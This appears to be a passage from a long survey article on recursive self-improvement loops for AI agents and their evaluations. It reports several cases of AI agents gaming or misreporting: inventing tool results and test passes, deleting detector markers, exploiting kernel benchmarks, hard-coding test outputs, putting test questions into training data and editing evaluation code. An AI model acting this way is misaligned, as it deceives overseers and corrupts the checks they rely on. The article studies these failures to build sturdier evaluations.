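Zhang and colleagues then tried the system on a different problem. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without calling any tool. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none.

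To detect invented tool use, the harness added markers to its log whenever the model really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating the log. An agent earned up to one point per task for avoiding invented tool use. If it invented none, it could earn up to another point for using tools in every call to the model. Scores were averaged over three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

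Over 150 rounds, one lineage reached a score of 1.67 without cheating. It improved the logging and tried fixes such as removing invented tool results from the model's text. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the markers from the log despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent tool results, but it no longer had markers to imitate, so the detector found nothing.

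This could not be seen from the score. Zhang and colleagues don't describe discovering it, but they monitored code changes, and the archive preserves each agent's edits. The edit that produced the perfect score deleted the marker lines and replaced them with a differently formatted record. Its comment, "Use structured format instead of text markers", reads like routine tidying. It is unclear whether the agent was trying to defeat the detector, but the system would have rewarded the edit either way.

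Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agents during self-modification, and found that agents cheated more often when they could see it. Hiding the code was not enough to prevent cheating, because the detector relied on a log that the agents could rewrite. H59 had likewise raised its rating by altering a record, not by changing how EURISKO calculated Worth. An evaluator's evidence therefore needs protection as well as its code, for example by having the tools keep the log outside the agent's code.

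At least the archive kept the honest lineage, which a search that retained only the top scorer would have thrown away.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine rests on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding benchmarks will also be better at improving itself, since editing its harness is a coding task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts from the finding that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), which builds on this work, makes the same point. An agent may score well because of a feature that leads to no further improvements, while an agent with a mediocre score may have a cleaner editing tool that many later improvements depend on.

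The Huxley machine therefore judges a potential parent by its clade, the agent together with all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, traces the name of the system to Huxley's notion of clades. Its measure, clade metaproductivity, is the share of all tests taken by members of the clade that they passed:

clade metaproductivity = passes in the clade ÷ (passes + failures in the clade)

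Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests, and its two children pass 8 of 20 each. A's clade, meaning A and its children, has passed 28 of 60, or 47%. Agent B passes only 10 of 20, but its children pass 13 and 15, so its clade has passed 38 of 60, or 63%. Selecting parents by individual score would favour A, while the Huxley machine would favour B.

A new agent has no descendants yet and few test results, so the search must allow for luck. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the search uses Thompson sampling. For each clade, it draws a random value from the range that the results so far make plausible, then expands the agent whose clade has the highest draw. A clade with many good results usually has the highest draw, but one with few results has a wide range and is sometimes chosen. Wang and colleagues prove that if the search knew every agent's true clade metaproductivity,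 which a real search can only estimate, it could implement Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The theorem assumes a fixed test and a fixed budget, and that only the agent chosen at the end counts.

This is the closest working version of selecting for successor quality. An agent reproduces because its descendants do well. Defining a "good successor" is still recursive, and therefore hard, but the measure ends the recursion by averaging the clade's test results so far.

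Wang and colleagues report that the resulting agent reached human-level coding performance. Iacob and colleagues later ran a version of the search with a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. With the model set to low reasoning effort, the evolved harness passed 75.0% of held-out tasks, compared with 68.8% for a standard harness. At high effort, the evolved harness lost its advantage, passing 82.1% compared with 83.0% for the standard one. The search also found its best agent after using about a sixth of its tokens and never improved on it. Choosing parents by their descendants makes a search more efficient but evidently doesn't keep it from stalling.

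It doesn't prevent cheating either, since descendants inherit an exploit along with the rest of the code. A clade founded by an agent that had deleted the markers would look highly productive. The measure does penalise lucky scores and exploits that later edits tend to break.

A clade may also be productive because it had a good starting point, rather than because its agents were skilled at making improvements. Separating the two would require giving an early agent and a later one the same harness to improve, with the same budget, and comparing the results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call this a swap test in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. They examined 114 studies of self-improvement and found 26 that claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four made such a comparison. The evidence for the Darwin Gödel Machine is weaker than a swap test. When Zhang and colleagues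 had the original agent make all the edits throughout a run, the gains tapered off quickly. This suggests that later agents were better editors, though they were also usually editing better code.

### Evolving the evaluator

All of these searches keep the evaluator fixed, so an exploit that works once keeps working. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves its evaluators too. Its name comes from a biological hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

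Iacob and colleagues divide the search into epochs. During each epoch, one frozen evaluator, such as a model that reviews scientific papers, grades all the agents. The search also evolves rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of cases that people have already judged. The evaluator with the best anchor score grades the agents in the next epoch. The search keeps the agents' code in the archive but erases every grade that the old evaluator affected, so an agent cannot keep a high grade that it got from a lenient evaluator.

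The effect was clearest in paper writing, which has no objective test. In a run with a fixed reviewer, the AI writer eventually got all 75 of its test papers accepted, although human reviewers had accepted only half of the papers in the anchor. When Iacob and colleagues allowed the reviewer to change, it was 91% accurate on the anchor, compared with 78% for the fixed one. Yet the better reviewer still accepted about 90% of its own writer's papers, so accuracy on human work evidently doesn't make a reviewer strict about machine-written work.

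They therefore added a second pressure. Whenever a new reviewer took over, the search collected the AI papers that the old one had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. In the main experiment, the reviewer from a Huxley-style search accepted 45% of human papers and between 64% and 86% of AI papers, depending on the writer. The reviewer evolved under the new pressure accepted 32% of human papers and about 30% of papers by the writers that had evolved in the same run. It agreed with human decisions less often, 80% of the time instead of 88%.

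This removed a bias that a writer could exploit, but the new reward is also a proxy. It treats every paper in the collection as deserving rejection, though nobody checked whether some were good. A reviewer could earn part of that reward just by recognising machine-written prose.

The writers also improved, at least as judged by other AI models. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of papers by the best co-evolved writer, compared with 21.8% for the Huxley-style writer. All four accepted more of the co-evolved writer's papers, including reviewers that had played no part in the search. But no human expert read the papers, and it is hard to know what acceptance by these reviewers means, because their acceptance rates for the same writer ranged from 5% to 86%.

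Results on mathematical proofs give more reason for caution. Iacob and colleagues evolved a proof writer together with a grader and compared it with a hand-built system on 20 olympiad problems. Three AI graders each gave the hand-built system full marks on 55% of the problems. The evolved writer got full marks on 60% from the grader it had evolved with, but only 40% and 45% from the other two. The writer may have learned to produce proofs that its own grader scores too highly. But the evolved grader agreed best with human marks on a separate set of proofs, so it may have been right where the others were wrong. Human graders could check this by marking the 20 proofs.

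In programming, ordinary tests guided the search alongside an evolved code reviewer. The best agent passed 82.1% of held-out DeepSWE tasks at low effort, against 75.0% for the Huxley-style search, a difference of only two tasks out of 28. The reviewers' judgement can hardly have helped much, because every reviewer before the last accepted at least 82% of patches that failed the tests, and the search had already produced its best agent before the last reviewer appeared. The last reviewer was far stricter. On patches that earlier reviewers had also judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, down from 85%, but only 47% of the correct ones, down from 89%.

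Iacob and colleagues measured leniency and bias in their evaluators but did not count how often agents cheated. They acknowledge that the anchor limits the whole method. Evaluators can drift with a weak or biased anchor, and even a good anchor keeps them accurate only on the kinds of cases it contains. For example, each of the first three replacement code reviewers scored higher on the anchor than the one it replaced, but still accepted nearly every failing patch.

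## Code improved over many rounds: GPU kernels and AIDE²

A kernel is a small program that runs on an AI chip and performs one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Training a model means running the same kernels over and over, so faster kernels make AI research cheaper. An evaluator can score a new kernel by running it and a trusted one on the same input, checking that the outputs match, and timing both. But AI systems have found many ways to pass such tests without writing a faster kernel.

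### A speedup that came from the test

In February 2025 Sakana AI, which also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Language models wrote kernels, and an evolutionary search built on the fastest ones that passed a correctness check. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as the usual versions in PyTorch, a software library common in AI research.

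Sakana had published its kernels, so outsiders could run them. Users of the social network X soon found that one of the most impressive was about three times slower than PyTorch. The test was flawed because it calculated the correct answer with PyTorch first, and the new kernel could then receive the same memory for its own output. A kernel that did hardly any work left the correct answer in that memory, so it passed the check and finished almost instantly. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found this exploit and others, and said it would revise its results.

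Sakana had taken its tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark in which AI systems write replacements for PyTorch operations. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revised version, describes the most common reward hacks and thanks outside teams, including METR and Sakana, for helping reveal the benchmark's limits. Some flaws were very simple. One task in the original version was to write a faster ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but all the test inputs were positive. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a GPT-5.5 kernel that returned its input unchanged and got a "speedup" of 374 times, the highest in the benchmark. The kernel did this only when the input matched the known test configuration, which makes an innocent mistake unlikely.

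Training can make such tricks more common. In early experiments for *Kevin* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to teach models to write kernels, a small model often copied the PyTorch version it was supposed to replace. It could rarely write a working kernel, so the copies were probably the only attempts that earned a reward, and training reinforced them. The researchers switched to a more capable model, but it sometimes rewrote only the operations that needed little compute and left the more demanding ones to PyTorch. They then gave no reward to any answer that used PyTorch's operations.

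### Faster alone, no faster in use

Checking for known tricks doesn't show that a kernel is useful. Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, measured usefulness more directly in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026). Its agents worked on 43 KernelBench tasks for 100 steps each, and saw only how fast a kernel ran by itself. Weco then used the finished kernel to train a complete model. It counted the result as reward hacking if the kernel was faster by itself but training was no faster or failed.

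By this measure, 73.8% of the kernel optimisations were reward hacking. On ten tasks from ALE-Bench, a set of contest problems such as scheduling and packing, the figure was 46.8%. There the agents saw scores on a limited set of test cases, and Weco measured real gains on the full hidden set. More steps made the problem worse. On kernels, the share of tasks with a gain on the visible score exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100.

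Some of these cases were honest work whose gains were too small to matter. Suppose a kernel takes up 1% of training time and an agent makes it twice as fast. Training then takes 0.5% less time, and ordinary variation between runs could easily make that look like a slowdown. The 73.8% includes these cases as well as exploits like switching off calculations that training needs. Neither kind helps build a better successor, so the figure is still a warning for a self-improvement loop.

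The results also make it hard to call one model more honest than another. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on kernels (84.0%) but the lowest on ALE-Bench (33.3%), while GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest on kernels (70.5%) and the highest on ALE-Bench (55.7%). The ALE-Bench figures are quite uncertain because they come from only ten tasks, but nothing here suggests that each model has a fixed tendency to cheat.

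Weco also tried having the agent review its own history for signs of reward hacking. With a 15% chance of a review after each step, the hacking rate on kernels fell from 78.5% to 61.5%, but it didn't fall at all with a 10% or 20% chance. There is no obvious reason why only the middle setting should work, so luck may explain much of the difference. Reviewing after every improvement lowered the kernel rate to 59.1% but raised the ALE-Bench rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

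A better test seems more promising. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside a real AI framework, where other computations immediately use its output. If a kernel returns an old stored answer, those computations will usually produce wrong results.

### Programs that work in parts

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the Weco study, moved from GPU kernels to whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees a written specification and tests of single features. Hidden tests then use several features together, in ways the specification already requires. SpecBench measures the gap between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

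Nearly every agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The worst gap between the two scores grew with program size, from 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines to 100 points on tasks over 25,000. More search didn't reliably close the gap, which widened for some agents.

The clearest exploit came from an agent that had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs and wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked them up. The lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected the lookup table because it had the higher visible score, much as in the worked example of two lineages.

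But such exploits were rare. Much more often, agents wrote parts that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code couldn't handle columns that came from joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking but accept that it wasn't deliberate. Even a C compiler that Claude wrote under human supervision had a 14.5-point gap, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs, which its developers' tests had never included. Weaker models had larger gaps, probably because they are worse at designing large programs, so SpecBench isn't a simple measure of dishonesty.

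Adding tests of combined features to the visible set cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but widened the gap on the compiler task by 25 points. Better tests help when an agent can do the work and lacks only the incentive.

### How AIDE² works

AIDE², which Weco described in September 2026, uses hidden scores to decide which changes to keep. It consists of two loops, one inside the other (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*).

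In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a program. It edits the program, runs it, reads a public score and repeats until it has spent a fixed budget on models and computing. It then submits one version. The tasks include training models, solving contest problems and improving other agents' harnesses.

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier research agents' code and results and rewrites the best agent so far. The rewritten agent does all the tasks with the same budget as its predecessors. AIDE² scores the programs this agent submits on private data the agent never saw, and averages the scores into a grade. The rewritten agent replaces the current best only if its grade is higher.

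An agent therefore gains nothing by overfitting its programs to the public score unless the private score also rises. The fixed budget prevents an agent from getting better results just by spending more. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, only the harness changes. Claude Opus 4.7 powered the outer loop throughout, and Gemini 3 Flash powered every research agent.

The main run lasted eight days and produced 100 agents, counting the original. The system accepted seven rewrites, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The final agent no longer always built on its highest-scoring attempt, but switched between five styles of solution, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite. When one style stopped producing improvements, the agent could continue the best program in another. It also summarised its history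 for the model instead of repeating all of it, which made its prompts about 7 times shorter on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others.

Luck alone could have produced the seven acceptances. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen and colleagues calculate that if every proposed change were worthless and scores varied only by luck, a loop that keeps each new record would still accept an average of 4.2 of 99 proposals. By the same reasoning, about one such loop in nine would accept seven or more. Two further AIDE² runs accepted only two and four rewrites, so the three runs averaged 4.3. Luck could also produce the whole rise in the grade if the typical error in a grade were about 0.03. The acceptance calculation assumes that each agent's luck is independent, but agents tested on the same tasks probably share some of it, which would mean fewer chance records.

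The better evidence of real gain comes from four outside benchmarks not used in the selection. On all four, the final agent beat the original and matched or beat the human-built one. Three resembled the selection tasks. The fourth was to speed up or improve the core of a physics-based weather model, which nothing in the run had prepared the agents for. In all three attempts at it, the evolved agents found the same kind of improvement, while the original and human-built agents each found something comparable at most once.

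The agent from step 47 beat the final one on two of the four benchmarks, although the system accepted two more rewrites after it. That may be chance, or the later rewrites may have suited the selection tasks better than research in general.

### Less cheating on unseen kernels

Srikanth and colleagues then returned to the kernel test, which the loop had not used. They again compared a kernel's speed in isolation with its effect on training, this time for 38 pairs of a kernel and a model.

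| Agent | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 55% |
| Agent from step 47 | 39% |
| Final agent, from step 85 | 32% |
| Human-built agent | 39% |

The evolved agent cheated less on a kind of task it had never practised, without losing ability elsewhere. If self-improvement mainly produced better cheats, we would expect the opposite. But the sample is small. Of 38 combinations, 55% is 21 cases and 32% is 12, and the final agent beat the human-built one by only about three cases. The same kernel can also appear in more than one combination, so the cases are not fully independent.

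Srikanth and colleagues say the loop never explicitly optimised for the decline. That is true of the kernel tasks, but selecting on private scores penalises agents whose public gains don't carry over. An agent that checks whether its improvements generalise would tend to score higher, and this habit could well transfer to kernels. Every time the model writes code, the final agent's harness also adds a notice that a private test will score the result and an instruction to prefer robust solutions. This text alone might account for some of the decline. Nobody has tested which rewrites were responsible.

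Another safeguard in the final agent was a rule meant to avoid solutions that scored high by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule over the outside tests, it never changed which solution the agent chose, so the presence of code that looks like protection against cheating isn't evidence that an agent cheats less.

The agent also repaired a flaw in the evaluation. One task's private scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and a patch in the agent's code prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues find it interesting that the system fixed the broken test instead of exploiting it. But agents had been losing points they had earned because of the crash, so fixing it was presumably also the best way to raise the grade. Code that can fix a scoring script might also be able to tamper with it.

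### Whether the evolved agent was a better improver

In the main run, the human-built agent did all the rewriting, even though the evolved agents were better at research tasks. To find out whether an evolved agent could take over the outer loop, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test, a version of the swap test. They started from the agent at step 47 and ran the outer loop for 50 steps, three times with that agent doing the rewriting and three times with the human-built one.

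The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The evolved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps, and the human-built one after about 40. But each agent had only three runs, so Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive, and they consider a decisive test too expensive. Both averages are close to the main run's 0.778, so this way of rewriting a harness may be nearing its limit with Gemini 3 Flash, whichever agent does the rewriting.

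AIDE² therefore shows that a loop can produce better research agents without sliding into cheating. It doesn't show that better research agents speed up the loop. Because the models were fixed, it also couldn't show whether a model would learn to cheat through changes to its weights.

### How a hidden test wears out

The research agents in AIDE² never saw the private data, but the outer loop read every grade and used it to decide what to try next. Each grade contains some information about the private tasks, and over 99 rewrites some of it leaked into the agents' code. With enough grades, a system can learn to do well on that particular test.

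In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish three sources of false promotions, meaning accepted changes that don't help on new tasks. The first is picking the best of several candidates, which favours lucky ones. The second is running many comparisons, which makes it likely that at least one is wrong by chance. Both errors would occur even with fresh test questions in every round, but standard statistical corrections can handle them. The third source is reusing test questions. If a loop designs new candidates using earlier results and then scores them on the same questions, the candidates depend on those questions, and the standard corrections no longer apply.

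Their remedy, called REUSE, hides the scores from the system that proposes changes and reveals only whether it accepted a candidate, and if so which one. The test can then influence the search only through this list of decisions, and one can count the possible lists. REUSE accepts a change only if the evidence is strong enough to account for every possible list. With one candidate per round, there are about 15 billion possible lists for a loop that has accepted seven changes before its 100th round.

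The required improvement grows much more slowly than the number of histories. Suppose the test has 10,000 questions, the old and new systems get different results on a tenth of them, and the designers accept a 5% risk of any false promotion in the whole run. By Sun and colleagues' formula, REUSE can reliably detect an improvement of about 1.0 percentage point in the first round and 2.8 points in the 100th. A smaller test can be reused for fewer rounds. With 500 questions, the two systems would differ on 50, and in the 100th round REUSE would not accept the new system even if it did better on all 50.

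Sun and colleagues had a small language model tune a program that predicts forest types. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates per round, and they repeated it 30 times. They measured true improvement on 50,000 separate examples. The results below are for three of the rules they compared, with a reused test of 2,000 examples.

| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted per run | False promotions in all runs | True gain (points) | Test overstated gain by (points) |
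|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate with any gain | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Same strict standard for every comparison | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

REUSE does better than the uniformly strict rule because it is more lenient in early rounds, when large improvements are easier to find. But the careless rule did just as well as REUSE in the end. About 19% of the changes it accepted were not real improvements, but they hardly affected the final result, presumably because each did little harm and later improvements made up for it. Chen and colleagues also note that studies of heavily used public benchmarks found less overfitting than the worst-case theory predicts.

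Mistakes may be harder to recover from with research agents. AIDE² had fewer chances to recover from one, and Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single falsely accepted rewrite can derail the later search. Sun and colleagues have not yet tested REUSE on coding agents or on training language models. REUSE also guarantees improvement only on tasks like those in the test, so an exploit that works on all such tasks would still pass.

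### What studies of self-improvement usually check

Most studies check their results less thoroughly than Weco did. Of the 114 studies in the October 2026 audit, 90 describe their own systems as RSI. Chen and colleagues found that 90% of these report some evaluation beyond the tasks used for development, but only 60% clearly test the final system on tasks that weren't used to select it. Just 22% report independent evaluations of at least two complete runs of the loop, so the rest can't rule out that their result came from a lucky run.

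The true figures may be even lower. Chen and colleagues used an AI assistant for most of the coding and had a person independently code a random sample of 30 studies. Where the two codings differed, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 cases. Among the RSI studies in the corrected sample, only 45% used untouched tasks and 14% evaluated repeated runs. These figures describe what papers report, so they don't show that the systems failed to improve.

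In 24 of the 114 studies, however, the researchers' own results show that some gains carried over only partly or not at all. A system called DataFoundry did best after two rounds, and its score on finance tasks fell from 66.1 to 58.3 after a third. In another study, changes to a harness raised the development score to 92.8, higher than any competing method's, but the score on unfamiliar tasks stayed within a point of its starting value. Most studies don't report the pairs of scores needed to detect such a difference.

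Held-out tasks don't help much if the grader is biased. Suppose a model that judges essays favours long ones, and a loop learns to write longer essays. New essay topics won't expose the problem if the same judge marks them. Chen and colleagues show that the final evaluation then overstates the gain by the amount of bias it shares with the original judge. Even a judge from another company may share the bias.

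### 123 rounds without a solved task

A loop can also pass reasonable tests for weeks without accomplishing its purpose. Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, had coding agents improve the software of a simulated kitchen robot. Its main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge and move anything already there. People could repair the evaluation, including its tests, but never wrote the robot's skills. After 123 rounds over several weeks, the agents had made many accepted improvements, but the robot had never completed the task.

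The agent had the ability to do better. At the start, the robot couldn't see the condiments. Once the evaluator reported this correctly, the agent requested a planning model, found a bug in it and built a skill for looking around. Wang concludes that improvements add up only if the agent learns the true cause of a failure, can change whatever would fix it, and has a test that can detect the improvement. Ordinary programming tasks usually meet these conditions, but the robot's tasks rarely did.

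The evaluator wrongly treated every point within a certain distance of the arm's base as reachable, which led to something close to cheating. The agent learned to park the robot at that distance, to within a millimetre in hundreds of recorded successes, and the arm then couldn't grasp anything. Wang doesn't regard this as adversarial reward hacking, since the agent met the evaluator's criterion, but it raised the proxy score without improving the robot's actual performance.

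The "top shelf" was a different kind of problem because the robot's vision software could find shelves but couldn't tell which one was on top. The agent could respond only by writing code, and it produced about 3,000 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds. Over 27 attempts, these rules always solved one recorded scene and never solved the other. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, correctly identified the top shelf in all four recorded views that Wang tried. The agent kept asking for repairs to the existing software until a person suggested this kind of model. It then installed some, but the first ones never ran on the robot because no skill called them.

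Long tasks caused another stall. The fridge task takes about fifteen steps, and most attempts failed at the first few. Suppose only 5% of attempts reach a certain step, and only 10% of those that pass it go on to finish. Raising that step's success rate from 50% to 80% would raise overall success by 0.15 percentage points, and only about two of 40 test runs would reach the improved step. The loop therefore kept working on the early steps, where it had plenty of failures to learn from. In round 118 it found a better way to grasp, which did better in repeated comparisons on new scenes and on a held-out task, but five more rounds passed without success on any task.

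Wang argues that the agent was rarely the bottleneck. The fridge task still failed after the experiment switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra after round 75, which gives this claim some support. But the tests and tasks also changed during this single long run, so their effects can't be separated from the model's. Other robot projects have done better. In ENPIRE, which Wang cites, coding agents reached near-perfect success on real tasks requiring dexterity, with a separate part of the system to reset the scene and verify the result.

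People made 113 repairs to Wang's evaluation and supporting software, about two for every change to the robot's skills that the loop accepted. The agent itself had often pointed out the fault when explaining why it declined to change a skill. Wang recommends letting such a loop propose repairs to its own evaluator, after replaying past decisions to see which would change. That could save a lot of human work, but it would also open up the part of the system that Lenat had to close off after H59.

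## Agents that are scored on the models they train

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE², the language model behind the agents never changed. In a more literal form of successor training, an agent trains another model and is scored on the result. The work is usually post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into one that follows instructions and uses tools.

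### Ten hours on one processor

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known benchmark that scores agents on the models they train. Each agent receives one of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and one of seven target tests, which cover mathematics, science, programming, tool use, creative writing and health advice. It has internet access and ten hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor, but no starter code or training data. It may use any method, as long as it doesn't train on the test's own questions, alter the test software or submit a different model. The benchmark then runs the finished model on the target test and combines the results of all 28 pairings into one score.

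The table adds later results that Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected or measured for *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*.

| Who trained the models | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5% |
| Nobody, but with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the first paper | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% |
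| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4% |
| The models' own developers | 51.1% |

Agents have gone from closing about a third of the gap between the base models and the official versions to closing about two thirds. The comparison is rough because the last three agents took a revised benchmark, which its team had hardened against reward hacking. Gao and colleagues also ran DeepSeek's model themselves, with extra instructions and datasets already downloaded. This setup probably didn't inflate the scores by much, since GPT-5.5 scored about the same in it as on the official leaderboard.

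Much of the early gain came from getting models to format their answers correctly. The benchmark weights its tests so that matching the official model on any one of them adds about 6.2 points. By that weighting, about 60% of Opus 4.6's gain came from two tests. The average score rose from 1.5% to 75.9% on the tool-use test, which requires a model to write a function call in an exact form, and from 8.5% to 25.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Random guessing on GPQA would score 25%. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% overall fairly easily by teaching base models to follow instructions and format their answers. The newest overall scores are above that, so they are better evidence of skill at training.

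The remaining gap between agent-trained and official models varies by task. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for GPT-5.6 Sol with one of the four base models, SmolLM3-3B. Sol's versions averaged 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. They did better than the official version at tool use (93.5% against 84.0%) and nearly as well on health advice, but much worse at creative writing (13.6% against 49.2%).

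An agent can beat a company's engineers on one test because it only has to do well on that test. In the first paper, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on tool use, while Google's own version scored 67%. Google was tuning a general assistant, but the benchmark scored the agent's specialist model only on tool use. A company that used this score as the reward for building a successor might well get a specialist too.

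Some gains also come from using a better model as a teacher, which a leading laboratory wouldn't have. DeepSeek's model used a larger model as a teacher in 10 of its runs, which the rules allow. Gao and colleagues point out that this is a relatively simple way to raise a score. It also can't directly take a lineage past its best member, because somebody has to supply the better teacher.

Agents can stall at this work without cheating. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), a study led by researchers at Tsinghua University, followed agents through 5,111 training runs. According to the newsletter Turing Post, the agents raised average scores from 10.4% to 23.0%, but they tried a different strategy from the one they started with in only about 2% of cases. Most of the time they adjusted settings. The study found that agents given an experiment journal, a library of training advice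 and a second agent to diagnose failures closed 75.1% of the gap to the official model on three tests, up from 48.6%. They still didn't change strategy, and extra computing power made almost no difference on the hardest tasks.

### Test answers in the training data

Rank and colleagues used a language model as a judge to audit each run's code and data. Flagged runs received the base model's score, so an agent gained nothing from cheating that the judge detected. Among the agents added in a later round of testing, the judge raised 23 flags for contamination, which means putting test material into the training data.

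Some of the cheating was crude. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and stated in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit to the test. Opus 4.6 was sometimes more careful. In some runs it copied programming problems from the test, adding "_custom" to the function names but leaving the logic unchanged. In others it looked up which tool-use questions its model had failed and wrote training examples to target them. After several failed attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official tuned version instead and explained why in its script.

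Other cases look more like mistakes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on tool-use test questions, but those questions are labeled "train" in a public dataset. Early in one run, the same agent noted that it must not use OpenAI's paid service to write training data, but used it for this about four and a half hours later, after several training attempts had produced garbled text. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the agent's working memory by then.

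The test software also needed protection, because in early trials an agent running on OpenAI's Codex edited the evaluation code to inflate its scores. According to PostTrainBench's website, the organisers repeated runs for five agents because of edits to the chat template, the code that formats a question before it reaches the model.

Rank and colleagues think that stronger agents cheated more, because Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. I doubt that this is enough evidence, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags.

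Opus 4.6 also had three times as many runs as some of the other agents, and the judge flagged one in seven of them. Kimi K2.5, which scored only 10.3%, cheated on four different tests in 28 runs, so its rate was at least as high. Skill may affect the kind of cheating more than the amount. If so, the judge would miss more of the strong agents' cheating.

### Training an agent to train

PostTrainBench measures agents without training them, so this cheating did not change them. Gao and colleagues trained models to do post-training. They built 281 training tasks, mostly from datasets in research papers, and recorded frontier models working on them. They kept 324 sessions after removing those with detected cheating, bad habits or no measurable improvement. Training on these sessions raised the PostTrainBench score of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters from 13.1% to 30.0%.

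The choice of training sessions greatly affected the results. Gao and colleagues compared three training sets on PostTrainBench-Lite, a shorter version with 12 pairings. A score of 0 means no better than the base model, and 100 means as good as the official one. The agent scored 26.1 when trained on sessions chosen only because they had improved a model. Choosing sessions only for good working habits raised the score to 30.7, and applying both filters raised it to 53.3. The exact figures are uncertain with so few pairings, but the result suggests that a successor's score alone is a poor guide to which behaviour to reinforce. The trained agents improved smaller models and never built a successor to themselves.

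The open project ai-trains-ai, which the software engineer Dan Austin released in July 2026, trains its outer agent with reinforcement learning instead of recorded examples. The agent is also a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. According to *AI Trains AI* (2026), it writes a complete training job for a small model: the data, tools, reward rules and settings. It also chooses whether to start from a model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. If the job passes a validity check, the small model trains on it once. A hidden test, much like the private scoring in AIDE², then scores the small model, and the result is used to update the outer agent's weights. The agent can't revise a job after seeing its result.

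The reward has three parts:

reward = 0.35 × validation efficiency + 0.60 × job quality + 0.05 × training speed

Validation efficiency depends on getting a job through the check without wasted attempts. Job quality combines the small model's final score with its improvement over the better of the two untrained models.

Over 54 rounds, the reward rose from about zero to a peak of 0.63 and ended at 0.55. At first the agent mainly learned to submit jobs that ran. Job quality improved later, from roughly 0.30 to 0.41, which adds only about 0.07 to the reward at a weight of 0.60. Part of this improvement may have come from starting more jobs from the larger model, whose share rose from 42% to 95%. A larger model tends to score higher even when the training plan is no better. Choosing a good starting model is part of the job, so this isn't cheating, but it can't keep raising the reward once nearly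 every job starts from the larger model.

The agent's training transferred somewhat to sorting incident reports, a type of task Austin had held out of training. Austin tested the agent on it ten times at each of four stages, and the average score rose from 0.40 to 0.44, then to 0.55 at round 34, before falling to 0.49 at round 54. According to the model card, *ai-trains-ai trainer agent (LoRA adapter, step 34)*, published under Austin's user name, Danau5tin, these averages are noisy, and the round 34 version was released because it did best on the held-out task. Because it was chosen for its high score, the 0.55 is probably somewhat inflated by luck.

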